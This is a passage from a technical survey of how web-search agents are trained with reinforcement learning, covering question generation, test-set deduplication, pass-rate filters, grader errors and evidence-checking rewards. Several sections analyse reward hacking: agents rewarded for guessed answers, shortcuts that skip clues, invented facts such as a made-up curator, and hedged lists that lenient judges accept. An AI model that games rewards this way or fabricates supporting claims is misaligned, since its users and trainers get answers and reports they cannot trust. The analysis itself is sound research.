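| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
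| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. LiveBrowseComp concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and that when they can't confirm a correct guess, misleading documents lead them to abandon it. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt required a guess, while the search prompt for most models included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembers the right museum but declines to name it because no page supports it scores 0, though a careful researcher might do the same. The drop from 26.1 to 6.2 therefore reflects both agents being misled and agents withholding answers they couldn't support.

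LiveBrowseComp also traced where the agents' search queries came from. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. The share passed 60% late in the search. Such queries can be reasonable, since a person looking for the museum would also think of likely ports and try them. The agents' handling of good evidence is more worrying. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

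The benchmark is designed to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but the scores for individual models show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points.

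The new questions don't seem to be harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp in similar amounts of time. But they may be harder for the agents for reasons other than memory. All the agents used the same search service, and if it indexes new and obscure pages poorly, that explains part of the drop. BrowseComp remains a fair guide to which agents do better. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

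Still, the closed-book results are a problem for training questions built from Wikipedia and other well-known pages, because pretraining covers those pages thoroughly. A generator can discard any question that the model answers without tools, but this misses partial memories. The model might recall only that some customs-house museum had a curator called Voss. It couldn't answer the question from that alone, but it could skip most of the search. The attempt would then look like research and earn the full reward. Questions built from obscure entities are safer, and so are questions about recent events, at least until the next model's pretraining data includes them.

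### Easy searches and copied test questions

A question that a model can't answer from memory may still be answerable with one good search. BrowseComp's question writers guarded against this with their five Google searches. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they also added clues to any question that another person could answer within ten minutes, so they did check the ten-minute target to some extent. LiveBrowseComp is stricter. It rejects a question if the answer appears in the first three pages of results for the question's own text, or if any of three people solves it within half an hour.

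Software can do a version of this with an agent in place of the person. The generator in *SAGE* (2026) receives a document and a target number of search steps, and writes a question. A search agent then tries to answer it, and the program judges whether the question is correct and difficult enough. If the question fails, the generator tries again with a record of what the search agent did. This record can be more useful than a bare rejection because it can show which clue to change. If the agent found the Skelhaven Museum by searching for customs houses, for example, the generator can change that clue.

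Generated questions that duplicate test questions may be good for training, but they inflate the test score. The risk is high in KARL, which generates its questions from the same documents that answer the test questions. Databricks split the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions into 230 for testing and 600 for validation, and used some of the 600 as examples for the generator.

KARL removes duplicates in two stages. It first discards any generated question whose answer exactly matches an answer in the validation set. Then, for each validation question, it retrieves the ten most similar generated questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether each pair concerns the same fact. Reversed pairs, such as "Who is the CEO of Apple?" and "Who is Tim Cook?", count as the same fact.

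One of the duplicates it caught concerned a co-founder of the South African football club Kaizer Chiefs, who died while trying to recruit a star player. The validation question asks for his nickname and gives the answer as "The Lip". The generated answer was "Motor Mouth", so comparing the answers letter by letter would have missed it. (The generated question also contained the words "motor mouth", so it gave away its own answer.)

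KARL describes this comparison only for the 600 validation questions. The procedure doesn't prevent the generator from independently producing one of the 230 test questions, whose supporting documents are in the same collection, though using separate examples makes this less likely.

### Pass rates

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures, as GRPO needs, is

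$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is about 0.99 at $p = 0.5$, 0.34 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, about twelve of every thirteen groups are wasted, and each group requires eight long searches. Very easy questions waste just as many groups, because the formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$.

KARL's model tries each question eight times, with up to 200 steps per attempt, and the program keeps only questions with mixed results. In the first round, 8,358 questions passed the duplicate check, so this filter requires roughly 67,000 attempts, or 55 for each question in the final set. KARL then trains on the attempts at the questions it keeps. A project that uses the eight attempts only as a filter, and makes new ones for training, can be less certain that the training attempts will have mixed results. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time may pass the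 filter by luck, but it has only a 34% chance of mixed results in eight new attempts.

A pass rate of 0 can mean that the question is broken or only that it is too hard for the current model. KARL reports results for a version of its agent trained only on BrowseComp-Plus questions. Of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, this version solved 37.2% at least once in 16 new attempts. Many of the rejected questions were therefore probably sound.

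*SearchArt* (2026) keeps some of these by giving hard questions to a stronger agent. If the agent reaches the reference answer at least once in $N$ attempts, the question stays, and the agent's successful trajectories can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate selected trajectories). One success is weak evidence that a question is sound, particularly when $N$ is large. The question may also remain useless for reinforcement learning if the weaker model never solves it.

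Pass rates also make ambiguous questions look better than they are. One of KARL's questions asks for the difference between the record number of Diamond Awards (for albums with very high US sales) held by any artist and the number held by the artist who broke the Beatles' record. Both descriptions fit Garth Brooks, so the literal answer is $9 - 9 = 0$. The reference answer is 3, which compares his nine awards with the Beatles' six. The model's eight attempts split evenly between 3 and 0, giving a pass rate of 0.5. That rate is ideal under the formula, even though the attempts differed only in how the model read a badly worded sentence.

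### How KARL's questions fared

To catch such cases, KARL sends questions with mixed results to a judge, again GPT-4o-mini. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the first 1,000 characters of each final answer, marked right or wrong. It rejects questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. KARL used the judge only in the first round.

| Short-answer questions | First round | Second round |
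|---|---|---|
| Generated | 13,882 | 8,244 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 8,358 | 7,050 |
| Left after all remaining filters | 1,218 | 1,336 |
| Share kept | 8.8% | 16.2% |

The judge accounts for little of the loss. It flagged 5.8% of question-answer pairs, or about 75 questions if that percentage refers to the pairs that reached it. Most of the others dropped out because the model solved them on every attempt or on none, and some because tool errors or time limits cut the attempts short. The two yields aren't directly comparable because the second round had no judge. The improved agent that wrote the second batch also solved many more of its own questions on every attempt, which suggests that writing hard questions becomes more difficult as the model improves.

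The judge's best catch was a wrong reference answer to a question about four technology companies. The question asked which company's first chief executive was not a founder but was appointed by an early investor who had become chairman. The reference answer was Tesla, whose first chief executive was a co-founder. Seven of the eight attempts correctly answered Apple, and the program marked all seven wrong.

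However, Apple's history is well known, and the judge doesn't search. If seven attempts named one obscure North Sea museum and one named another, the judge would have little evidence besides the agents' own explanations. The judge probably works best on famous subjects, which are also the ones the agent is most likely to answer from memory.

### What the remaining errors do to training

Under GRPO, the one wrong attempt at the Tesla question would have received a large bonus as the only attempt marked correct, and each of the seven correct attempts would have received a small penalty, so training would have made the wrong answer more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls a rewarded wrong answer a false positive and an unrewarded right answer a false negative. A wrong reference answer can cause both errors at once.

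A second valid answer produces only false negatives, but these also harm training. If three attempts at the "between the wars" question name the Skelhaven Museum, three name the other museum that fits, and two give up, the first three get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Training then discourages finding the other museum exactly as much as it discourages giving up.

How much this matters overall depends on the kind of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) randomly flipped rewards while training models on maths problems with GRPO, so that 10% of wrong attempts earned 1 and 20% of correct attempts earned 0. Corrections based on these error rates brought the results close to those from clean rewards. Random flips do relatively little harm because a correct attempt still earns more on average (0.8) than a wrong one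 (0.1). A wrong reference answer reverses this order for every attempt at that question.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answers of this second kind. Earlier work had claimed that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that its supposedly all-wrong training data contained correct answers. Models trained on data that really was wrong scored 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than models trained on clean data, and the improved algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. In a database-query task, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

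Part of the loss in maths may be missed learning, since the model learns nothing from a question when none of its attempts match the wrong reference answer. Wrong answers could do more harm in search questions. KARL uses the same model to generate and solve questions, so some attempts are likely to repeat a misreading that produced a wrong reference answer, and training would reward them for it. Databricks inspected some of the judge's rejections by hand and found them justified, but it didn't test whether removing those questions improved the trained agent.

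## Training the agent when only the final answer is scored

Most projects train on their filtered questions in two stages. They start with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful trajectories. Then they run GRPO with an exact-match reward while the agent searches the live web or a stored copy of it.

### Imitation before trial and error

Fine-tuning comes first because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that already succeeds occasionally. A model that rarely searches, or writes its searches in a format the software can't parse, will fail all eight attempts at a hard question and learn nothing.

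For this stage of WebSailor's training, Alibaba kept a stronger model's trajectory only if it reached the correct answer, contained more than five tool calls and ran to no more than 32,000 tokens. Alibaba then discarded the stronger model's reasoning, which was wordy enough to crowd out the search results, and had another model write a short justification for each step. That model had access to the step's result, so WebSailor was trained partly on reasoning written with hindsight.

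The number of training examples varies widely. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that was trained first on 492 trajectories, then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated questions. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent, OffSeeker, on 33,000 trajectories.

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch adds a stage before fine-tuning. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the developers first continued pretraining a 30B model on large amounts of synthetic agent behaviour, such as plans, tool calls and decisions between possible next steps. They then fine-tuned it on complete trajectories, first of up to 40,000 tokens and later of up to 128,000. WebSailor's length filter would have removed over a fifth of these examples because they exceed 32,000 tokens.

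### Searching at training speed

The second stage is slow because every attempt involves real searches. In *QUEST* (2026), the agent makes eight attempts at each question, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt. A run of 80 training steps uses 32 high-end GPUs, half to generate attempts and half to update the model. *Vision-DeepResearch* (2026), which trains an agent that searches with images as well as text, reports that a few very long attempts took up most of a batch's running time. Running attempts independently, so that one slow page doesn't hold up the others, raised throughput more than tenfold.

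Live search also fails at random. If the search service goes down halfway through an attempt, the agent scores 0 for a failure it didn't cause. The Tongyi team therefore put software between the agent and the web that stores earlier results, retries failed requests and switches to a backup search service. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a similar server for attempts that often reach 128,000 tokens.

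A stored collection of documents avoids most of these problems. The Tongyi team tested its training methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2024 and used the live web for the final run. The reward rose similarly in both settings, which is reassuring for groups that can't afford live search.

### How the grader errs

Tao and colleagues, who generated the TRACE questions, clean up the formatting of each answer and the reference answer, then check whether the two strings match. They add a small bonus for a well-formed answer. String matching would reject "12th Cavalry" as an answer to one of Tongyi's sample questions, because the reference answer is "12th Cavalry Regiment".

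WebSailor's reward gave a weight of 0.9 to a judge model's assessment of the answer and 0.1 to correct formatting. Tongyi's reward had no formatting bonus because fine-tuning had already taught the agent the format.

Judge models are more likely to err by being too lenient. A judge might accept "the 12th Cavalry, or possibly the 7th", or a paragraph that mentions the right regiment among several. If it did so consistently, GRPO would reinforce hedging, because a list of candidates would be marked correct more often than a single name.

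The choice of judge also affects published test scores. The Tongyi team used GPT-4o to grade BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Gemini 2.0 Flash for the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark, and Qwen2.5-72B for two others. *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4 Flash throughout. A difference of a point or two between papers may come from the judges.

Even a perfect grader would give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so an agent that can't find the answer loses nothing by guessing.

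### Attempts that run out of room

Many attempts reach the limit on tool calls or tokens before producing an answer. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the Skelhaven Museum question, two answer correctly, three answer incorrectly and three hit the limit. The table gives the GRPO advantages under three ways of treating the unfinished attempts.

| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
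|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, like a wrong answer | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score 0, but leave them out of the update | 1.73 | −0.58 | no effect |
| Score −0.2 | 1.70 | −0.36 | −0.77 |

Scoring unfinished attempts as wrong discourages long searches, including one that was a single page away from finding the museum. Adding a penalty for unfinished attempts discourages long searches more. *AgentRL* (2025), which covers general agent tasks rather than search in particular, sets this penalty at −0.2. In this example, running out of room is then penalized about twice as heavily as answering wrongly, so an agent close to the limit does better to name any museum than to leave the attempt unfinished.

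*VSearcher* (2026) uses unfinished attempts to compute the group's average but not to change the model. Tongyi also leaves out some failed attempts, such as those that exceed the length limit, because training on all of them was unstable and could eventually make the model collapse. Leaving out overlong attempts removes the direct penalty on long searches, but some pressure to keep searches short remains because only attempts within the limit can earn a 1.

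### One score for every step

GRPO computes one advantage for each attempt, so every token in the attempt gets the same one, from the first query to the final answer. (Tongyi's version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it favours rare successes less strongly. A lone success among eight attempts gets 1.75 times what a success gets when half the attempts succeed, compared with 2.65 times in standard GRPO.)

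Suppose an agent finds a list of converted customs houses on its ninth step, identifies Marten Voss on its fifteenth, and on its fortieth confuses his sister with another fencer and names the wrong museum. Training makes all forty steps less likely, although only the last was a mistake. Another agent might spend 25 steps reading about lighthouses, then find the museum's website by chance and answer correctly. Training would reinforce those 25 steps too.

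These errors average out over enough attempts, since useful steps occur more often in successful ones. But if a good opening query raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, it takes about 300 attempts, half with the query and half without, for the difference to reach two standard errors, and a group has only eight. Training also pools evidence across questions, so the agent can learn that lists are good places to start without seeing the same question 300 times.

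Two projects that both reward only the final answer can still put different pressure on length if they average over tokens differently. Tao and colleagues average within each attempt first, so a failed attempt of 40,000 tokens counts as much as one of 10,000, and each token in the longer attempt gets a quarter of the weight. Tongyi averages over all the tokens in the group, so longer failures count for more.

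Tao and colleagues measured what the uniform score costs. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the reference answer is, given everything found so far. If $d_k$ is the remaining distance after $k$ calls (the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant), the next call earns

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the distance gets a credit of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged gets 0. The method passes some of this credit back to earlier calls, because a search often helps only when the agent opens a page the search found. It then adds the result to the ordinary advantage with a weight of 0.2.

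With everything else unchanged, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 30.0% to 35.6% for a 4B model and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30B model. Each result comes from a single training run, but both models improved. *FALCA* (2026) also scores individual turns. Tao and colleagues' method still needs a short reference answer, because a frozen model can't usefully estimate the probability of one particular report.

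### What each stage contributed

Many published scores describe only the finished agent, so it is often hard to tell how much reinforcement learning added. For example, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, the best result among the open agents in its 2025 comparison but less than half of what the leading agents score now. Besides reinforcement learning, its training included extra pretraining, fine-tuning and a final step that averaged the parameters of several variants, so its score can't be credited to any one step.

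The table lists BrowseComp scores for agents whose training stages can be separated. Zhou and colleagues compiled the first two rows from other projects' results, and the remaining rows come from Tao and colleagues' runs with plain GRPO.

| Agent | Fine-tuned first? | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2, 30B | Yes | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepDive, 9B | Yes | 5.6% | 6.3% |
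| Qwen3, 4B | No | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3, 30B | No | 4.4% | 10.8% |

WebSailor-V2 gained 11 points from reinforcement learning, but it already had more than two thirds of its final score before that. DeepDive's gain was about nine questions out of 1,266, which could easily be chance, and its score on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. The two 30B models gained more than the smaller ones, but four runs with different data are hardly enough to establish a pattern.

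The original WebSailor started from Qwen2.5, an older family of Alibaba models. Its 32B version scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, while the same model without WebSailor's training scored 0.1% in another group's search framework. Its developers found that reinforcement learning raised the share of questions solved in one attempt proportionally more than the share solved at least once in three attempts. So it mostly made the agent more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve.

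They also tried skipping the fine-tuning. The untuned model improved more during reinforcement learning because it started lower, but it still finished well below the fine-tuned one, especially on BrowseComp. They concluded that models can hardly discover sophisticated search strategies by trial and error alone.

That conclusion may hold only for older models. Tao and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and still raised the 4B Qwen3 model from 7.2% to 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with plain GRPO. *KARL* also skipped fine-tuning. Its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, already scored 44.7% on the same benchmark, and the version trained only on BrowseComp-style questions reached 59.6%. Newer models have probably learned much of what fine-tuning used to teach them before search training begins.

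ASearcher, by Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, is another early case without fine-tuning. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and ended at 42.1 on xbench-DeepSearch and 52.8 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The abstract of *Beyond Ten Turns* describes these as gains of 46.7% and 20.8%. The first can't be in percentage points, because the agent would have started below zero. Read as relative gains, they imply starting scores of about 28.7 and 43.7. (A summary posted with the paper gives 40.6% for xbench-DeepSearch, so even the relative figure is uncertain.)

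### Longer searches, or better ones?

ASearcher is also usually cited as evidence that this training teaches persistence. Some earlier projects had allowed at most ten turns per attempt, which *Beyond Ten Turns* criticises for ruling out complex strategies. ASearcher allowed 128, and during training some of its attempts went past 40 tool calls and 150,000 tokens of output. These figures are extremes, and they don't show how much a typical search grew or whether the extra calls helped.

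WebSailor's experiment suggests that agents can also learn to run long searches by imitation. The fine-tuned version made many tool calls from the start of reinforcement learning and kept making about as many. The version without fine-tuning made steadily more calls during training, but always far fewer than the fine-tuned one. Tao and colleagues likewise saw searches lengthen under plain GRPO, starting from an untuned 4B model.

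In KARL, the median trajectory on BrowseComp-style training questions fell from 50 steps in the first round to 20 in the second. This comparison is misleading by itself, because the improved agent wrote new questions for the second round, and those may have needed fewer steps. The first round also included many attempts that ran to the 200-step limit.

Databricks has a better comparison, on 87 test questions for which the original model and both trained versions found every necessary document in each of two attempts. From the original model to the first trained version to the final one, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% to 71%. Most of the original model's searches came after it had retrieved everything it needed. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, it made an average of 134 searches after that point, compared with 56.5 for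 the final version. The documents for these questions were presumably among the easier ones to find, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent behaves when documents are hard to find.

The opposite trends probably reflect how long each agent searched before training. GLM 4.5 Air often searched until it ran out of steps, so its shorter searches were more often correct, while a small untuned model tends to stop early, so its longer searches were more often correct. Both GRPO and KARL's own method, which trains repeatedly on large batches of saved attempts, reinforce whatever search length goes with correct answers.

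The limit on response length also affects training. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* compares agents with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, all trained on questions selected using the 64,000-token agent. During training, responses got longer for the 64,000-token agent, stayed about the same for the 48,000-token agent and got shorter for the 32,000-token agent. The Tongyi team interprets the shorter responses as a sign that the agent found more efficient solutions. That may be partly right, since the reward rose for all three agents. But the 32,000-token agent also reached the lowest reward, and it may have learned partly to do well on the questions it could solve within its limit.

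Training may have improved KARL's summarizing more than its searching. When an attempt grows too long, the agent summarizes its history and continues from the summary, so the final-answer reward trains both the summaries and the searches. Databricks tested the two skills separately by having one model search and another summarize. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for the version trained only on questions of that type.

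| Model that searches | Summaries by the original model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 54% |
| Trained | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the searcher adds two or three points, and replacing only the summarizer adds ten or eleven. The agent's biggest gain therefore seems to have come from keeping the right facts, though this comparison doesn't isolate memory perfectly, because a summary can include tentative conclusions as well as notes. The agent's searches also became more varied. After the same number of queries, the final KARL agent had seen 37% more distinct documents than the original model.

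KARL's record on stopping at the right time is mixed. On one question with five clues, the original model tried to verify all five and used up its 200 steps without answering. KARL answered once it had verified most of them, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. On another question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps, while KARL kept going and found the correct answer on step 155.

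On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, KARL had the figures in its search results but kept looking for a page with the total already worked out, and quit after 13 queries without answering. Databricks found that KARL gave up early more often than the original model, and suggests that it may have learned a spurious link between short searches and correct answers. Giving every step in an attempt the same score would help such a link form, because easy questions produce short successful attempts, and training reinforces the decision to stop along with every other step.

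### OffSeeker's case against live training

Zhou and colleagues argued in January 2026 that reinforcement learning on the live web isn't worth its cost for most research groups. In a trial run with GRPO on an 8B model, 50 steps took 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes each, and cost about $350 in search fees. They estimate that search fees came to more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive. These figures exclude hardware, and the 8B run in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* used 16 GPUs for 20 hours.

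Their alternative starts with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories from proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then makes several attempts at each question, a judge model scores them for logic, factual correctness and overall quality, and the program pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst. About 21,000 such pairs serve for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons between saved attempts. For a better trajectory $T^+$ and a worse one $T^-$, it minimizes

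$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(T^+) - \Delta(T^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta(T) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(T)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a trajectory, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the better trajectory becomes more likely relative to the worse one. No new searches are necessary during this step.

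The table compares the result with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with live reinforcement learning, which Zhou and colleagues tested themselves.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuned | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
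| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |

Each agent scores higher on three of the six benchmarks, and most of the gaps are small for benchmarks of this size (xbench-DeepSearch has only 100 questions). Splitting them evenly is a respectable result for a method without live training. But WebExplorer leads on both versions of BrowseComp and on xbench-DeepSearch, which depend most on long searches, so live training may still help on such tests.

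The claim that OffSeeker rivals much larger agents is weaker. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor's 32B version, but that agent started from an older model. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.7, and WebSailor-V2 scored 44.1, up from 28.3 before reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues consider reinforcement learning dispensable, but their own table includes this gain of nearly 16 points from it.

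OffSeeker's reported search cost during training is also zero. That figure leaves out the cost of the searches in the 33,000 trajectories and of the proprietary models that generated them, but other groups can now reuse the published data for free.

Reinforcement learning does not require paying for live search. Tao and colleagues trained their agents entirely on stored documents, without search fees, and the agents still improved on live-web benchmarks. KARL's search tool runs on the same machines as the agent and handles more than 500 queries a second on each machine.

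Databricks also compared reinforcement learning with imitation by fine-tuning the original model on the successes and failures of two specialist agents it had trained with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model did about as well as KARL on the kinds of task it had trained on. Combining several parallel attempts raised its average on those tasks from 69.1 to 75.3, but its average on four unfamiliar kinds of search task rose only from 59.4 to 59.6. Combining attempts improved KARL's results on both groups of tasks.

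## Right answers reached by wrong routes, and rewards that check the evidence

Suppose three attempts at the question about the Skelhaven Museum all name the right museum, so each earns a reward of 1. The first confirms all five clues on web pages before answering. The second finds a list of converted customs houses on the North Sea coast, guesses Skelhaven and stops. The third does the same, but also makes up a claim that the first curator was a botanist called Henrik Lund whose brother rowed at the 1924 Olympics.

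GRPO then reinforces every token of all three, including the sentence about Henrik Lund. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the museum's name, but in a report the claim about Lund would appear as fact.

Shortcuts also have an advantage in training because they are more likely to finish within the token limit. In an invented example, suppose only 45% of thorough attempts finish, but those that do always name the right museum, while shortcuts always finish and are right half the time. The average reward is 0.45 for the thorough route and 0.5 for the shortcut, so training gradually makes the shortcut more common. If the limit were long enough for 80% of thorough attempts to finish, training would favour the thorough route.

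Generated questions often allow shortcuts. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks which academic journal published a writer's research on African literature containing the word "polyphony". The question also describes a European concert tour that ended in the year of a film about a US president. An agent can ignore the tour and the film and search for the article. It could even guess the answer, *Research in African Literatures*, from the research topic.

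### Correct answers with missing evidence

Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, counted how often Search-R1 reached correct answers by flawed routes. Search-R1 is an early search agent whose training also rewarded only the final answer. The study used 500 questions from each of three older question sets. Human reviewers classified the errors, starting from labels that a language model proposed. The table gives the main results as percentages of the correct answers.

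| Reasoning behind correct answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 80.4 | 44.9 | 56.3 |
| A claim with no evidence | 11.3 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| A claim based on an irrelevant document | 4.3 | 29.9 | 9.1 |

The last column covers only about 56 correct answers. Search-R1 also averaged fewer than four steps per question. Newer agents take dozens of steps, which gives them more chances to go wrong, but they use much stronger models, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

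Luo and colleagues roughly measured how much of the evidence an agent finds in longer searches. They had an agent make eight attempts at each of 320 generated questions, and a judge model checked which of the facts behind each question the agent had found. Correct attempts tended to find more of the facts, with a median of 42% against 26% for wrong attempts, but most still found less than half. The 42% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the facts aren't needed to reach the answer. For example, an agent can find a journal without knowing a film's release date.

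### Scoring the evidence behind a correct answer

Rewarding citations is an older idea. WebGPT, a 2022 system, learned from people's preferences between answers with citations, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward citations on generated short-answer questions, whose clues can serve as a checklist.

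Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact statements, with a placeholder for everything the agent has to identify. The museum question might become:

1. E0 opened in the 1920s.
2. E0 occupies a former customs house.
3. E0 is in E1, a port on the North Sea.
4. E2, a naturalist, was the first curator of E0.
5. E3, a sibling of E2, competed at the Olympics.

A judge model then checks the agent's final response against each statement in three steps. First, the response must name every entity in the statement. Second, the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites must support the statement with those names filled in. At most 20 cited pages count, so the agent can't gain by citing everything it saw. Third, a chain of supported statements must connect the statement to the answer. If the agent names a real naturalist with an Olympian sister but never shows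 that he worked at the museum, statement 5 doesn't count because, although supported, it isn't connected to the answer.

The evidence score $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass all three steps. Zhang and colleagues divide it by the highest evidence score in the group of attempts to get $\hat{R}_r$, and combine it with the exact-match reward $R_0$:

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_0 + \alpha R_0 \hat{R}_r, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

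Both terms contain $R_0$, so a wrong answer earns 0 however good its evidence. A correct answer earns at least 0.7.

Suppose four attempts at the museum question consist of a full solution, a shortcut that cites only the list of customs houses, and two wrong answers. The list supports statements 2 and 3, so the shortcut's evidence score is 0.4 and its reward is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$.

| Attempt | Statements met | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Reward with evidence | Advantage |
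|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Shortcut | 2 of 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Each wrong answer | no effect | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |

Training still reinforces the shortcut here, but less strongly than the full solution. In the earlier example with the token limit, this reverses the preference, since the thorough route now earns 0.45 on average and the shortcut 0.41. The shortcut would still earn a higher average reward if it succeeded more than about 1.2 times as often as the thorough route.

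The effect is much stronger on questions that the agent has nearly mastered. If seven of eight attempts are full solutions and the eighth is a shortcut, all eight get the same exact-match reward and the model learns nothing from them. With the evidence score, the shortcut gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones would get under exact match. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small difference in reward becomes a large advantage when nothing else varies.

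The evidence score may have no effect on hard questions. If the only correct attempt used a shortcut and no other attempt has better evidence, dividing by the group's best score turns its evidence score of 0.4 into 1, and it receives the full reward.

An invented fact also scores no worse than a missing one. The response with Henrik Lund, an invented curator, meets two of the five statements, the same number as the response that doesn't mention a curator.

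Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, by hand on ten trajectories. The judge was right on 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. Those trajectories came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't cover weaknesses in the judge that the agent could have learned to exploit during that training.

A correct answer can also make a judge less critical. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a report that gives the right essay title but falsely claims that every constraint was independently verified. When the researchers asked models to find errors in the trajectory, many reported none. Zhang and colleagues' judge is probably less prone to this, because it sees only the statements and the page contents when it checks the citations.

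### Why the gain vanished with more room

Zhang and colleagues trained 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3 on questions from *DeepDive*. They fine-tuned each model on 832 trajectories from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions, with eight attempts at each. In this second stage, any attempt that exceeded 64,000 tokens of context (everything the agent has read and written so far) scored 0. The table gives BrowseComp scores at that limit and at twice that limit.

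| Training | 4B, 64,000 | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.7 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Then exact-match reward | 12.9 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Then evidence reward | 13.9 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Training with the exact-match reward raised the 30B agent's score by 3.8 points at 64,000 tokens but lowered it by 1.6 points at 128,000. Increasing the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the fine-tuned agent's score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the agent trained with the exact-match reward and 6.9 for the one trained with the evidence reward.

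The likely explanation is that the fine-tuned agent hit the shorter token limit on many questions it could have answered, because it had learned from trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens. Exact-match training taught it to finish sooner, partly by skipping clues. This helps under the shorter limit, where guessing is better than running out of tokens before answering. Under the longer limit, a thorough search can also finish, so skipping clues is no longer an advantage.

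A drop of 1.6 points on BrowseComp could be chance, but the averages over all four benchmarks in the experiment look similar. At 64,000 tokens, exact-match training raised the 30B agent's average by 6.4 points and the 4B agent's by 4.9. At 128,000 tokens, it lowered the 30B agent's average by about half a point and the 4B agent's by 1.6.

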